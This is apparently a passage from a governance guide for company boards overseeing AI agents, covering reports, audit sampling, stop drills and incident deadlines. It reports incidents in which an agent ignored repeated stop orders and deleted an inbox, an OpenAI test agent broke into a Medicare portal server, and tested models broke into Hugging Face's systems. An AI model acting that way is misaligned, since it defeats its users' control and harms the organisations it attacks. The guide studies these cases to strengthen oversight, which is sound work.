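Large banks can divide AI oversight among several committees. Commonwealth Bank of Australia treats AI as a material risk and oversees it through its existing risk committees, while a separate model risk committee supports the approval of AI models. The wholesaler has no risk or technology committee, and three agents hardly justify creating one. Its audit committee is best placed to oversee them, because the purchasing agent schedules payments and the committee already meets the outside auditor. The committee's written terms should mention emails and confidential data. Otherwise its members may reasonably assume that they are responsible only for the accounts.

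The full board should still set the agent's main limits itself and read the same page that the committee reads. If the company used an agent to handle patients' records, a risk committee would be a better choice, because the worst errors would involve privacy rather than money.

AICD and the Human Technology Institute say a committee of managers can bring together expertise from across the business and speed up decisions on new systems. But its members run the agents or depend on them, so the committee can't replace oversight by directors.

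### A one-page report

AICD and the Human Technology Institute want reports to cover where the company uses AI, how well the systems perform and where risks are growing, without unnecessary technical language. PwC's sample measures include the share of AI uses sorted by risk, the share of high-risk systems that have passed tests, and the number of significant incidents that reached senior leaders. These suit a company with hundreds of AI systems, but the wholesaler's directors would not learn from them how many payments an agent scheduled or how many of its drafts the buyers refused.

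The wholesaler's report for July to September might contain the first three columns of this table. The fourth column is for the directors to keep in mind.

| Measure | July–September | April–June | What the figure can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 3, plus 1 found without approval | 2 | Agents that nobody has found |
| Changes in authority | 1: may round order quantities up to a full carton, if this adds less than $200 | 1: replies to suppliers no longer need approval (reversed on 14 May) | Vendor updates that change the agent's behaviour but not its delegation |
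| Purchasing agent's actions | 19,500 emails read; 5,200 sent; 1,040 records changed; 260 payments scheduled, worth $1.1 million | Similar | A few risky emails among thousands of harmless ones |
| Approvals refused | 36 of 1,820 requests (2%) | Not counted | Whether anybody reads the requests |
| Planted errors caught | 26 of 65 (40%) | Not tested | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Limits | 0 breached; 41 attempts blocked | 0 breached; 12 attempts blocked | Limits that are too loose; actions that nobody logged |
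| Errors and losses | 11 known errors; $2,300 lost | 17 known errors; $16,000 in dispute | Errors that nobody has noticed |
| Time to stop the agent | 6 minutes, in a test on a Tuesday morning | Not tested | Nights and holidays; payments already on their way |
| Overdue reviews | 1: late-payment assistant, by five weeks | 0 | Reviews that somebody finished on time without looking closely |

**Refusals.** A refusal rate of 2% may reflect good drafts or careless review, and the planted errors help to show which. Suppose 12 of the 36 refused requests contained real errors, and the buyers merely disliked the wording of the other 24. If the buyers catch 40% of errors, there were about 30 errors in all, and most of them got through:

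*errors missed = 12 ÷ 0.4 − 12 = 18.*

This assumes that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones. Because only 65 errors were planted, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 28% and 52%, which puts the number of missed errors between 11 and 31. That range is wide, but it suggests that the report's count of 11 known errors is too low.

The agent accepted the 8% price rise on pans in May, but the April–June column shows no breaches because the settings allowed the email. A director who looked only for breaches would have missed the most expensive error of the spring. The row on changes in authority shows the cause, but a quarterly report would have reached the board in July, two months after the email. The finance chief should therefore see changes in authority within days.

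Management can make an error rate look better by dividing the errors by a larger total. The 11 known errors are 0.04% of the agent's 26,000 actions, but 0.17% of the 6,500 actions that sent a message, changed a record or scheduled a payment. The second figure is a better measure because the first also counts 19,500 emails that the agent only read. The board should choose the second total and keep it, so that nobody can improve the rate by having the agent read more emails.

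A director may also be tempted to ask a chatbot to summarise the board papers. In ASIC v Bekier, an Australian case decided this year, Justice Michael Lee said that getting help from AI was not objectionable, but warned against a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-made summaries without an agreed policy. A summary could easily leave out the unapproved agent in the first row, and a single page is short enough for directors to read themselves.

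### Who checks the figures?

The purchasing manager supplies most of these figures and is also accountable for them. Assurance means that people who don't run the controls check them. It can come from internal auditors, who work for the company but should report to the audit committee, or from an outside firm.

The Governance Institute of Australia says internal auditors should treat agents as a governance matter and not leave them to IT. It wants regular audits of whether agents stay within their delegations, obey the law and behave consistently, with outside assurance or certification for riskier uses. PwC also suggests independent validation of high-risk systems. PwC sells such work, but the advice is sound, because an IT specialist who has accidentally switched off an approval requirement is unlikely to notice by checking their own settings.

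The wholesaler is probably too small to employ an internal auditor, but it can hire one for a few days a year. The auditor could log in as the agent and try every prohibited action, recount the refusals from the logs, and get a list from the mail system of the planted drafts that somebody approved. She could also run her own search for unapproved agents.

The annual audit of the accounts may not cover any of this. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead someone who relies on the accounts, and a common rule of thumb sets that level at about 5% of pre-tax profit. If the wholesaler's pre-tax profit is $2 million, the level is $100,000, far above the quarter's $2,300 of losses. A leaked price list wouldn't appear in the accounts. The company can pay an accounting firm separately to run a list of tests and report the results.

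A vendor's security certificate may show that the vendor protects its own computers, but the vendor's auditor won't have checked whether a customer lets its agent edit bank details. The Governance Institute of Australia suggests that boards ask how far management relies on vendors' claims without checking them.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor randomly selects 300 of the 5,200 emails the agent sent in the quarter, checks each one against the order and the contract, and finds no mistakes. The finance chief may want to tell the board that the agent makes no mistakes.

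But if 1% of all the emails were faulty, each one in the sample would have a 99% chance of being sound. The chance that all 300 were sound would be

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,*

or about one in 20. Auditors often accept a risk of that size, so she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. She can't say much more than that. The agent sends 20,800 emails a year, and 1% of them is about 200 faulty emails.

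If a sample has no faults, dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same limit. To get the limit down to 0.1%, she would need to check 3,000 emails and find no faults. At two minutes per email, that would take 100 hours instead of ten. If she found one fault in the 300, her best estimate of the fault rate would be 0.3%, but the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises every fault. If she notices only 60% of them and finds no faults in a sample of 300, the error rate could still be about 1.7%, or nearly 350 faulty emails a year.

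Software errors also tend to come in groups. Panellists at the launch of the AICD guide warned that small errors in automated systems can be far more correlated than people's errors (Shaw, 2026, *Governing AI in the agentic era*). If the vendor replaced the model on 1 September, only about 100 of the 300 emails come from the new version. Finding no errors in those 100 supports an upper limit of about 3% on the new version's error rate. The auditor should therefore draw a new sample after each major update instead of averaging over the quarter.

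Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare but dangerous messages. If only 20 of the 5,200 emails mention prices, a sample of 300 will contain about one of them and has a 30% chance of containing none. The auditor can read all 20 in well under an hour, so she should do that first and use the random sample for the rest.

### Asking for a case to be reconstructed

Directors can test the records by choosing a few actions the agent has taken and asking management to explain them. The Governance Institute of Australia recommends that boards oversee this kind of sampling to see whether the company can explain the agent's reasoning and whether the results match what the board approved. Directors should ask for the audit trail entries rather than the agent's own written reasoning, which is weak evidence.

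Each quarter, the chair of the wholesaler's audit committee might pick one payment, one email and one changed record, and ask the purchasing manager to find out by the next afternoon who allowed each one. If the manager needs two weeks and help from three departments to trace the payment, the audit trail isn't working, even if the payment was correct.

The chair should pick a payment from the bank statement and an email from the mail server's list, rather than from the audit trail, which may be incomplete. She shouldn't let management suggest the cases, because people naturally offer the ones they understand.

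Three cases a quarter are too few to give a good estimate of the agent's error rate. Even if management explains all 12 cases in a year, as many as a fifth of the agent's actions might still be impossible to reconstruct. The exercise is worth an hour of the committee's time because a single case that management can't explain can reveal a missing log or an approval that nobody remembers giving. It also gives the directors some experience of what the agent does, which they won't get from percentages.

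### The White House accord

Six companies that develop AI or make the chips for it accepted a similar structure for their own boards when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the structure has four layers. The company monitors its models. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

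The AI Responsibility Accord is voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a single page that the president called "self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard adds that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could pass audits that examined quite different things.

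At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed on dates. They are to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of the year. The White House said they "will aim to have" a board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It is too early to judge whether the committees will do anything beyond holding meetings.

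Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, but her question is fair to ask of an accord that lets each company hire its own auditor. Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they audit pay them. In the United States, a public regulator inspects the firms that audit listed companies, but the accord sets up nothing comparable for AI auditors.

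The accord covers the safety of models, not how customers use them. An auditor might confirm that OpenAI's controls stop a model from breaking into other companies' systems, but the wholesaler's agent could still use the permissions the wholesaler gave it to pay a false invoice. The wholesaler's board could still copy the practice of having the committee hear from the internal team and the outside auditor separately, so that a manager who plays down a problem risks the directors hearing about it from someone else.

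### What boards do in practice

Most large companies report that someone at board level is responsible for AI, but far fewer report a way of measuring the risk. IBM commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all working for organisations with at least 1,000 employees. It ran from 14 to 24 September 2026. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 98% of respondents' organisations had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a board committee for AI. Only 37% had given the board an estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance, and 13% required independent assurance or certification of AI from suppliers and partners.

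The 98% is hard to reconcile with the Human Technology Institute's Australian survey, in which only about a fifth named the board as primarily responsible. But the surveys asked different questions, and a company can assign oversight to its board while holding the chief executive responsible for results. IBM's 26% may also be too high, because it relies on executives' own descriptions and some may have counted a committee of managers. PwC's figure for technology committees, which comes from data on US boards, is 17%.

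In IBM's survey, 80% of respondents said an AI incident had reached their board or senior executives in the past year. Of these, 40% said they had changed their AI policy as a result. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* points out that the others may have responded with training or a software fix, and that IBM sells AI and consulting. An incident reaching the board also doesn't prove bad governance, because a company that told its directors nothing would have had no such incidents to report.

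Many directors are unhappy with the information they get about AI. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, published in September, covers about 600 directors of US public companies. Only 18% rated the measures they get linking AI's results and risks to business performance as good or excellent. For information about AI strategy, the figure was 46%, according to OKDIARIO's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, a Spanish news report on the survey. Directors seem to hear more about the company's plans for AI than about its results. PwC advises boards on this subject, so it benefits if directors feel badly informed, but the directors have little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance.

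### Do directors know enough?

Directors who don't understand AI may not be able to supervise it. In PwC's survey, 71% of directors named AI as the skill their board most needs to strengthen. About half wanted to replace at least one colleague, and 39% of those gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% in 2025. Yet when choosing a new director, 81% consider cultural fit very important, and only 27% say the same of specialised expertise.

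Directors may also overestimate their knowledge of AI. Shaw reports that Louise McElvogue, a company director, cited Boston Consulting Group research in which 75% of board members thought they knew at least as much about AI as their fellow directors. The research also found that 40% of chief executives said their boards lacked a practical understanding of how AI would drive growth. Chief executives may say this about any board that resists a project they favour, so the 40% figure doesn't measure only directors' knowledge.

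How much expertise a board needs depends on what it has to judge. A director can ask whether the agent can change a bank account number, or have somebody try it during the meeting, without understanding how the model works. But a director without technical knowledge may not think to ask whether the log records every file the agent opens. AICD and the Human Technology Institute suggest training, recruiting a director with the right skills, or forming an advisory committee of experts. They also warn against relying too much on outsiders. A board can also rely too much on its own expert if the other directors stop asking questions whenever she seems satisfied.

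Evidence that experts or committees improve results is mostly indirect. *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, cites a KPMG survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries. In the survey, 11% said their organisations were getting measurable results from AI at scale, and over 80% of that group said they had the governance to manage AI risk, including attention from the board. The firm concludes that mature governance distinguishes successful companies. However, the same people reported both the success and the governance, and a company that does well with AI can more easily afford committees.

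Research on older subjects is more careful but has similar problems. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, found that US companies with a financial expert on the audit committee were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found that companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a security breach, mainly when the committee was new. Some boards may have created the committee because they already had a security problem, and a new committee may uncover breaches that nobody would otherwise have reported.

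Boeing already had a board safety committee when a door plug blew off one of its planes in 2024. The accident doesn't prove the committee was useless, since nobody knows what would have happened without it, but it is a reason for the wholesaler's board to spend money on testing controls before looking for an AI specialist. If a board seat becomes free, a former auditor or purchasing director may be more useful than a software engineer, because they will know how people steal from a purchasing department.

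## Stopping an agent and dealing with an incident

The only figure about emergencies in the wholesaler's quarterly report to its directors is from a test on a Tuesday morning, when it took six minutes to stop the purchasing agent. A real incident may begin at night, and the first person to notice may be a buyer who has never seen the agent's settings. She will probably try to stop the agent by typing a message, which is also how she gives it work.

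### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue tried to stop an AI agent by typing a message to it, and it didn't work. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI do what people intend. She had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small Apple computer at home. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it worked well for weeks on a test inbox that contained nothing important. She then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting.

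An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's working material approaches that limit, the software condenses the older part into a summary, a step developers call compaction. Yue's main inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her instruction to wait was lost in the process. The agent carried on clearing the inbox.

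Yue posted a screenshot of what followed. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands to delete her mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the agent's processes. The agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

This explanation comes from Yue, and compaction may not be the whole cause. It can't explain why the agent also ignored three new messages. The model receives a typed message as more text. It may not process that text until the current commands have finished, or may give it less weight than the original task. Ending the process works regardless of how the model handles the message, because no program is left to run the next command.

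Some products also have a stop command that the surrounding software carries out without involving the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw's stop command is the plain word "stop". If so, her messages may have failed because they contained other words. Few people will remember the exact wording while an agent is deleting their mail, so a button is safer.

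Afterwards, the agent saved Yue's instruction in a file that compaction doesn't affect. This makes the instruction harder to lose, but the agent might still not follow it, and its account could still delete mail. Yue's weeks of testing had missed the fault because the test inbox was too small to trigger it. The wholesaler should therefore test both the agent and its stop button on a copy of the full purchasing mailbox.

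### How to stop an agent

A plan for stopping an agent should allow for behaviour that nobody foresaw. In July, for instance, models that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The wholesaler's plan could have seven steps:

1. **Halt the process.** Somebody switches the agent off on its control page or ends the program on the computer where it runs.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** IT disables the agent's account and cancels its passwords, keys and tokens. A token is a temporary digital pass, and some tokens keep working for an hour or so after IT disables the account.
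3. **Cancel what is waiting.** Delayed emails and scheduled payments sit in other systems, which will carry them out even if the agent no longer exists.
4. **Look for other agents.** Evans and colleagues point out that agents can create new ones, often automatically. IT should also look for scheduled tasks and for mailbox rules, such as one that forwards mail to an outside address.
5. **Preserve the records.** IT copies the audit trail, the settings and the agent's working files before anybody restarts or reinstalls it.
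6. **Restore the data.** The purchasing department corrects what the agent changed or deleted.
7. **Return the work to people.** A named buyer takes over the mailbox.

The second step matters most if the agent runs on a vendor's computers. The wholesaler can't end a process there itself, and the vendor's control page may not be working, but the wholesaler can still block the agent's account in its own mail and payment systems. If nobody is sure where an agent runs, IT should start by revoking the agent's credentials.

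When an agent has entered wrong data, it is better to list its changes from the audit trail and reverse them one by one than to restore a backup. Suppose the agent began entering wrong quantities on Tuesday and somebody noticed on Thursday. Restoring Monday's backup would remove the errors, but also every correct change the buyers had made since then. Reversing the agent's changes individually is feasible when there are about 80 a week. Recovering deleted mail is more urgent, because mail systems typically erase it permanently after a few weeks.

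### What nobody can undo

A sent email is the hardest thing to reverse. Outlook's recall function works only on messages to people in the same organisation, and Gmail's "Undo" only delays sending by up to 30 seconds. If the agent has sent one manufacturer's price list to a competitor, the wholesaler can ask the competitor to delete it, but the competitor's sales staff may already have read it. If the email accepted a price, a correction may come too late to prevent a contract.

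A named buyer should phone the supplier as well as send the correction, because the supplier has just received a wrong message from the purchasing address and has reason to doubt the next one.

A company can sometimes recover a payment if it acts quickly. It can usually cancel a payment that hasn't left its account. Once a wire transfer has arrived, the company's bank can only ask the receiving bank to return the money, and a fraudster may move it within hours. The finance department should therefore phone the company's bank before investigating how the payment happened.

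Nor does correcting a record undo what people did while it was wrong, such as turning away a delivery.

### Who may order a stop

Evans and colleagues want companies to be able to stop an agent immediately, without specialised technical knowledge. At the wholesaler, every buyer, every accounts clerk and the IT specialist should be allowed to press the stop button without asking anyone first. A mistaken stop does little harm because the agent sends only about ten emails in a working hour. If a buyer stops it needlessly for an hour, about ten suppliers wait a little longer for an answer.

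Restarting an agent needs stricter rules than stopping one. A buyer who told the agent to clear a backlog by Friday has a reason to switch it back on before anyone knows what went wrong. After a minor error, the purchasing manager should decide whether to restart it. After an incident serious enough to report to the board, the finance chief should also have to agree.

These rules would suit a hospital less well, because suddenly stopping an agent that sends patients their appointment times could make people miss treatment. The hospital's managers could prepare a partial stop that removes the agent's permission to change or cancel appointments but lets it keep sending reminders. The wholesaler could also use a partial stop, for example one that lets the agent keep sorting mail but not send any.

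Directors should know who can shut off an agent at any hour, including nights and weekends, but they shouldn't operate the switch themselves. If nobody can shut it off at a given hour, the agent shouldn't be able to send emails or make payments then.

### How to time a drill

Evans and colleagues recommend testing the ability to stop an agent like any other business continuity measure. In June, cybersecurity agencies of the five countries behind May's guidance on agents gave similar advice about cyber attacks. According to a summary by RIMPA (2026), an association of records managers, leaders shouldn't assume existing controls are sufficient and must be confident that they will work in a real incident. Cyber Daily reports that the agencies also advise testing response plans and focusing on rapid containment and recovery.

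A drill for stopping an agent can produce very different times depending on when the clock starts. Suppose IT runs one on a Saturday, with the agent sending harmless messages to a test address.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:00 | The agent sends the first faulty message |
| 21:10 | An automatic alarm texts the purchasing manager |
| 21:40 | She reads the text |
| 21:44 | She switches the agent off from her phone |
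| 22:20 | The IT specialist revokes the credentials |
| 22:30 | A finance clerk cancels two test payments due on Monday |
| 22:35 | IT tries the agent's old login and token, and every system refuses them |

Management could truthfully report that it stopped the agent in four minutes, 44 minutes or 95 minutes. The board should ask for the time from the first faulty action to the last refused login, which here is 95 minutes, and separately for the time to the halt. The six minutes in the quarterly report was probably only the time the switch took, since everybody was at work and knew about the test.

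The time it takes to notice an error usually matters more than the time it takes to press the button:

*faulty actions = actions per hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop).*

If the mail system limits the agent to 20 emails an hour, an agent that fails at 21:00 and stops at 21:44 can send about 15. If it fails at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody notices until 08:00 on Monday, it can send 1,240. An alarm that halts the agent automatically, for instance after two refused attempts at a prohibited action or an unusual number of emails in an hour, would help the wholesaler far more than shortening the last step from four minutes to two.

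It is reasonable for the wholesaler to run one drill a quarter, with at least one a year at night or on a holiday. It should also repeat the drill when it gives the agent a new tool, because each tool may have its own credentials and queue.

### Doing the work without the agent

A company that can't manage without its agent will hesitate to stop it, so Evans and colleagues also want a back-up plan that keeps the service to customers running.

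If a person needs one minute to read and sort an email, three minutes to write one or change a record, and six minutes to schedule a payment, doing the agent's weekly work by hand would take 51 hours. That is more than one full-time job, and a department that has cut staff since it bought the agent won't have the time. The buyers would have to start with payments that are due and messages about this week's deliveries, and send everyone else a standard reply.

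Buyers also have to know how to do the work without the agent. After a year, some may never have scheduled a payment themselves. Once a quarter, after the drill, the department could leave the agent off for half a day and do the work by hand. The purchasing manager would find out which passwords have expired and which suppliers' instructions exist only in the agent's prompt.

### The Medicare portal breach

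Stopping an agent promptly depends on people passing on what they know. An incident at OpenAI this year shows how long that can take. OpenAI builds agents, so its position differs from the wholesaler's, but almost 100 pages of released Australian government messages show how the news passed from one office to the next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges the messages in a timeline.

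On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without logging in, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

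OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff found the email the next afternoon in a daily check of that inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

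The news took 93 days to get there. The breach went unnoticed for up to 55 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before it wrote, and the news spent the last nine days inside the Australian government.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also attributes the delay to staff having thought of the breach as a technical situation and so written to technical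 staff.

Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies those affected even before it fully understands what happened, and that it told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours. This is a large improvement, but it is a single case. Ten days after the hearing, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had rated two of them critical but hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

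The date when OpenAI's directors learned of the Medicare breach doesn't seem to be public. Information Age's timeline doesn't mention the board's safety and security committee. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story, reports that two employees warned top executives months before the attacks that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to release the models on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously. The story doesn't establish whether anyone passed the warning to the board, but executives trying to meet a release date are poorly placed to decide whether directors need to hear it.

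### When to tell the board at once

A board can list the events it wants to hear about immediately, so that management doesn't decide whether to report them. The board should define these events by type, not by seriousness, because working out how serious an incident is takes time. When an AI agent broke into a government website, Services Australia's staff rated the breach as low in impact. That was a fair description of the damage, but the minister needed to know about the breach regardless.

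The wholesaler's list might look like this.

| Event | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent completes a prohibited action | It changes a manufacturer's bank details |
| An error may cost more than $10,000 | It accepts a price increase worth $16,000 |
| Confidential or personal data reaches an outsider | It attaches the wrong supplier's contract |
| The agent acts after a stop, or nobody can stop it within 30 minutes | An old token still opens the mailbox |
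| Part of the audit trail is missing or altered | The mail server recorded 40 emails that the trail lacks |
| An outsider notices first | A manufacturer asks why it has received a competitor's prices |
| A legal reporting deadline may have started | An email exposes employees' personal data |

"At once" also needs a definition. The company could require the finance chief to phone the chair of the audit committee within four hours of anyone at the company learning of the event, and to write to all the directors within a day. If he can't be reached or his decision is part of the problem, the purchasing manager should phone the chair instead.

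The first message to the chair can be very short: "At 14:10 the agent sent one supplier's prices to another. We stopped it at 14:16. We don't yet know whether it sent any others. We'll send the next update at 18:00." Staff can write this without an investigation, and it tells the chair that the agent has been stopped, which is what she most needs to know.

Too many calls would wear the directors out. The wholesaler can estimate how many its list would produce by checking it against past events. Between April and September, the only call would have been about the price rise on pans. The fraudster's two attempts to change bank details would not have led to a call, because the purchasing system blocked them, but the audit committee should still receive a separate report about them. One call in six months is bearable, but one a week would mean that either the agent was unfit for its work or the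 list was too long.

Managers may worry that a director who hears about an incident early will start giving orders, which would slow down the people dealing with it. In the first hours, the chair should ask whether the agent has stopped, whom the company has to notify and whether the managers need outside help. The minutes should record when she heard and what she asked.

### Legal reporting deadlines

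No general law requires a company to report that its AI agent has made a mistake. A duty to report usually depends on what the mistake affected, such as personal data, an essential service or the value of listed shares.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
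| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy and health | Early warning of a significant incident in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a further month |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Four hours after classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
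| US Securities and Exchange Commission, Form 8-K | US listed companies | Four business days after deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors |
| California and New York breach laws | Businesses holding certain personal data about residents | 30 days to tell the people affected |
| Australian Privacy Act | Government agencies and most larger businesses | 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then notice as soon as practicable if it is likely to cause serious harm |

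The GDPR's reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a breach, while the US deadline for listed companies runs from when the company decides that an incident is material. The GDPR allows 72 hours, so a company that learns at 5:30 pm on a Friday that its agent has emailed customers' personal details to a stranger has until 5:30 pm on Monday. A US listed company that decides on Friday that an incident is material has until Thursday. It can't gain time by putting off the decision, because the rule requires it to decide without unreasonable delay. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the GDPR's 72 hours to 96, so companies should check which figure is in force.

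An organisation may report an incident late even when it has a deadline. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* cites a government audit which found that, between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time.

The deadlines in AI-specific laws mostly bind the companies that build models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Fortune (2026) reports that the article sets deadlines of 15 days, and two days for the most severe incidents, but these come from a voluntary code of practice. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, but for systems used in recruitment and credit this duty begins only in December 2027.

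Australia may go further. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, though it didn't publish the review's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it doesn't yet oblige companies to report. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government hasn't set the deadline and that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The police told parliament that they hadn't investigated the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't support HeadTopics' statement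 that the OpenAI agent broke no current law.

For the wholesaler, contracts will often set the shortest deadlines. A supplier's confidentiality clause may require immediate notice of a leak, and crime and cyber insurers can refuse a claim that arrives too late. The finance chief should keep a printed sheet with these deadlines and the phone numbers of the bank, insurer, vendor and lawyer, because the incident may affect the company's email.
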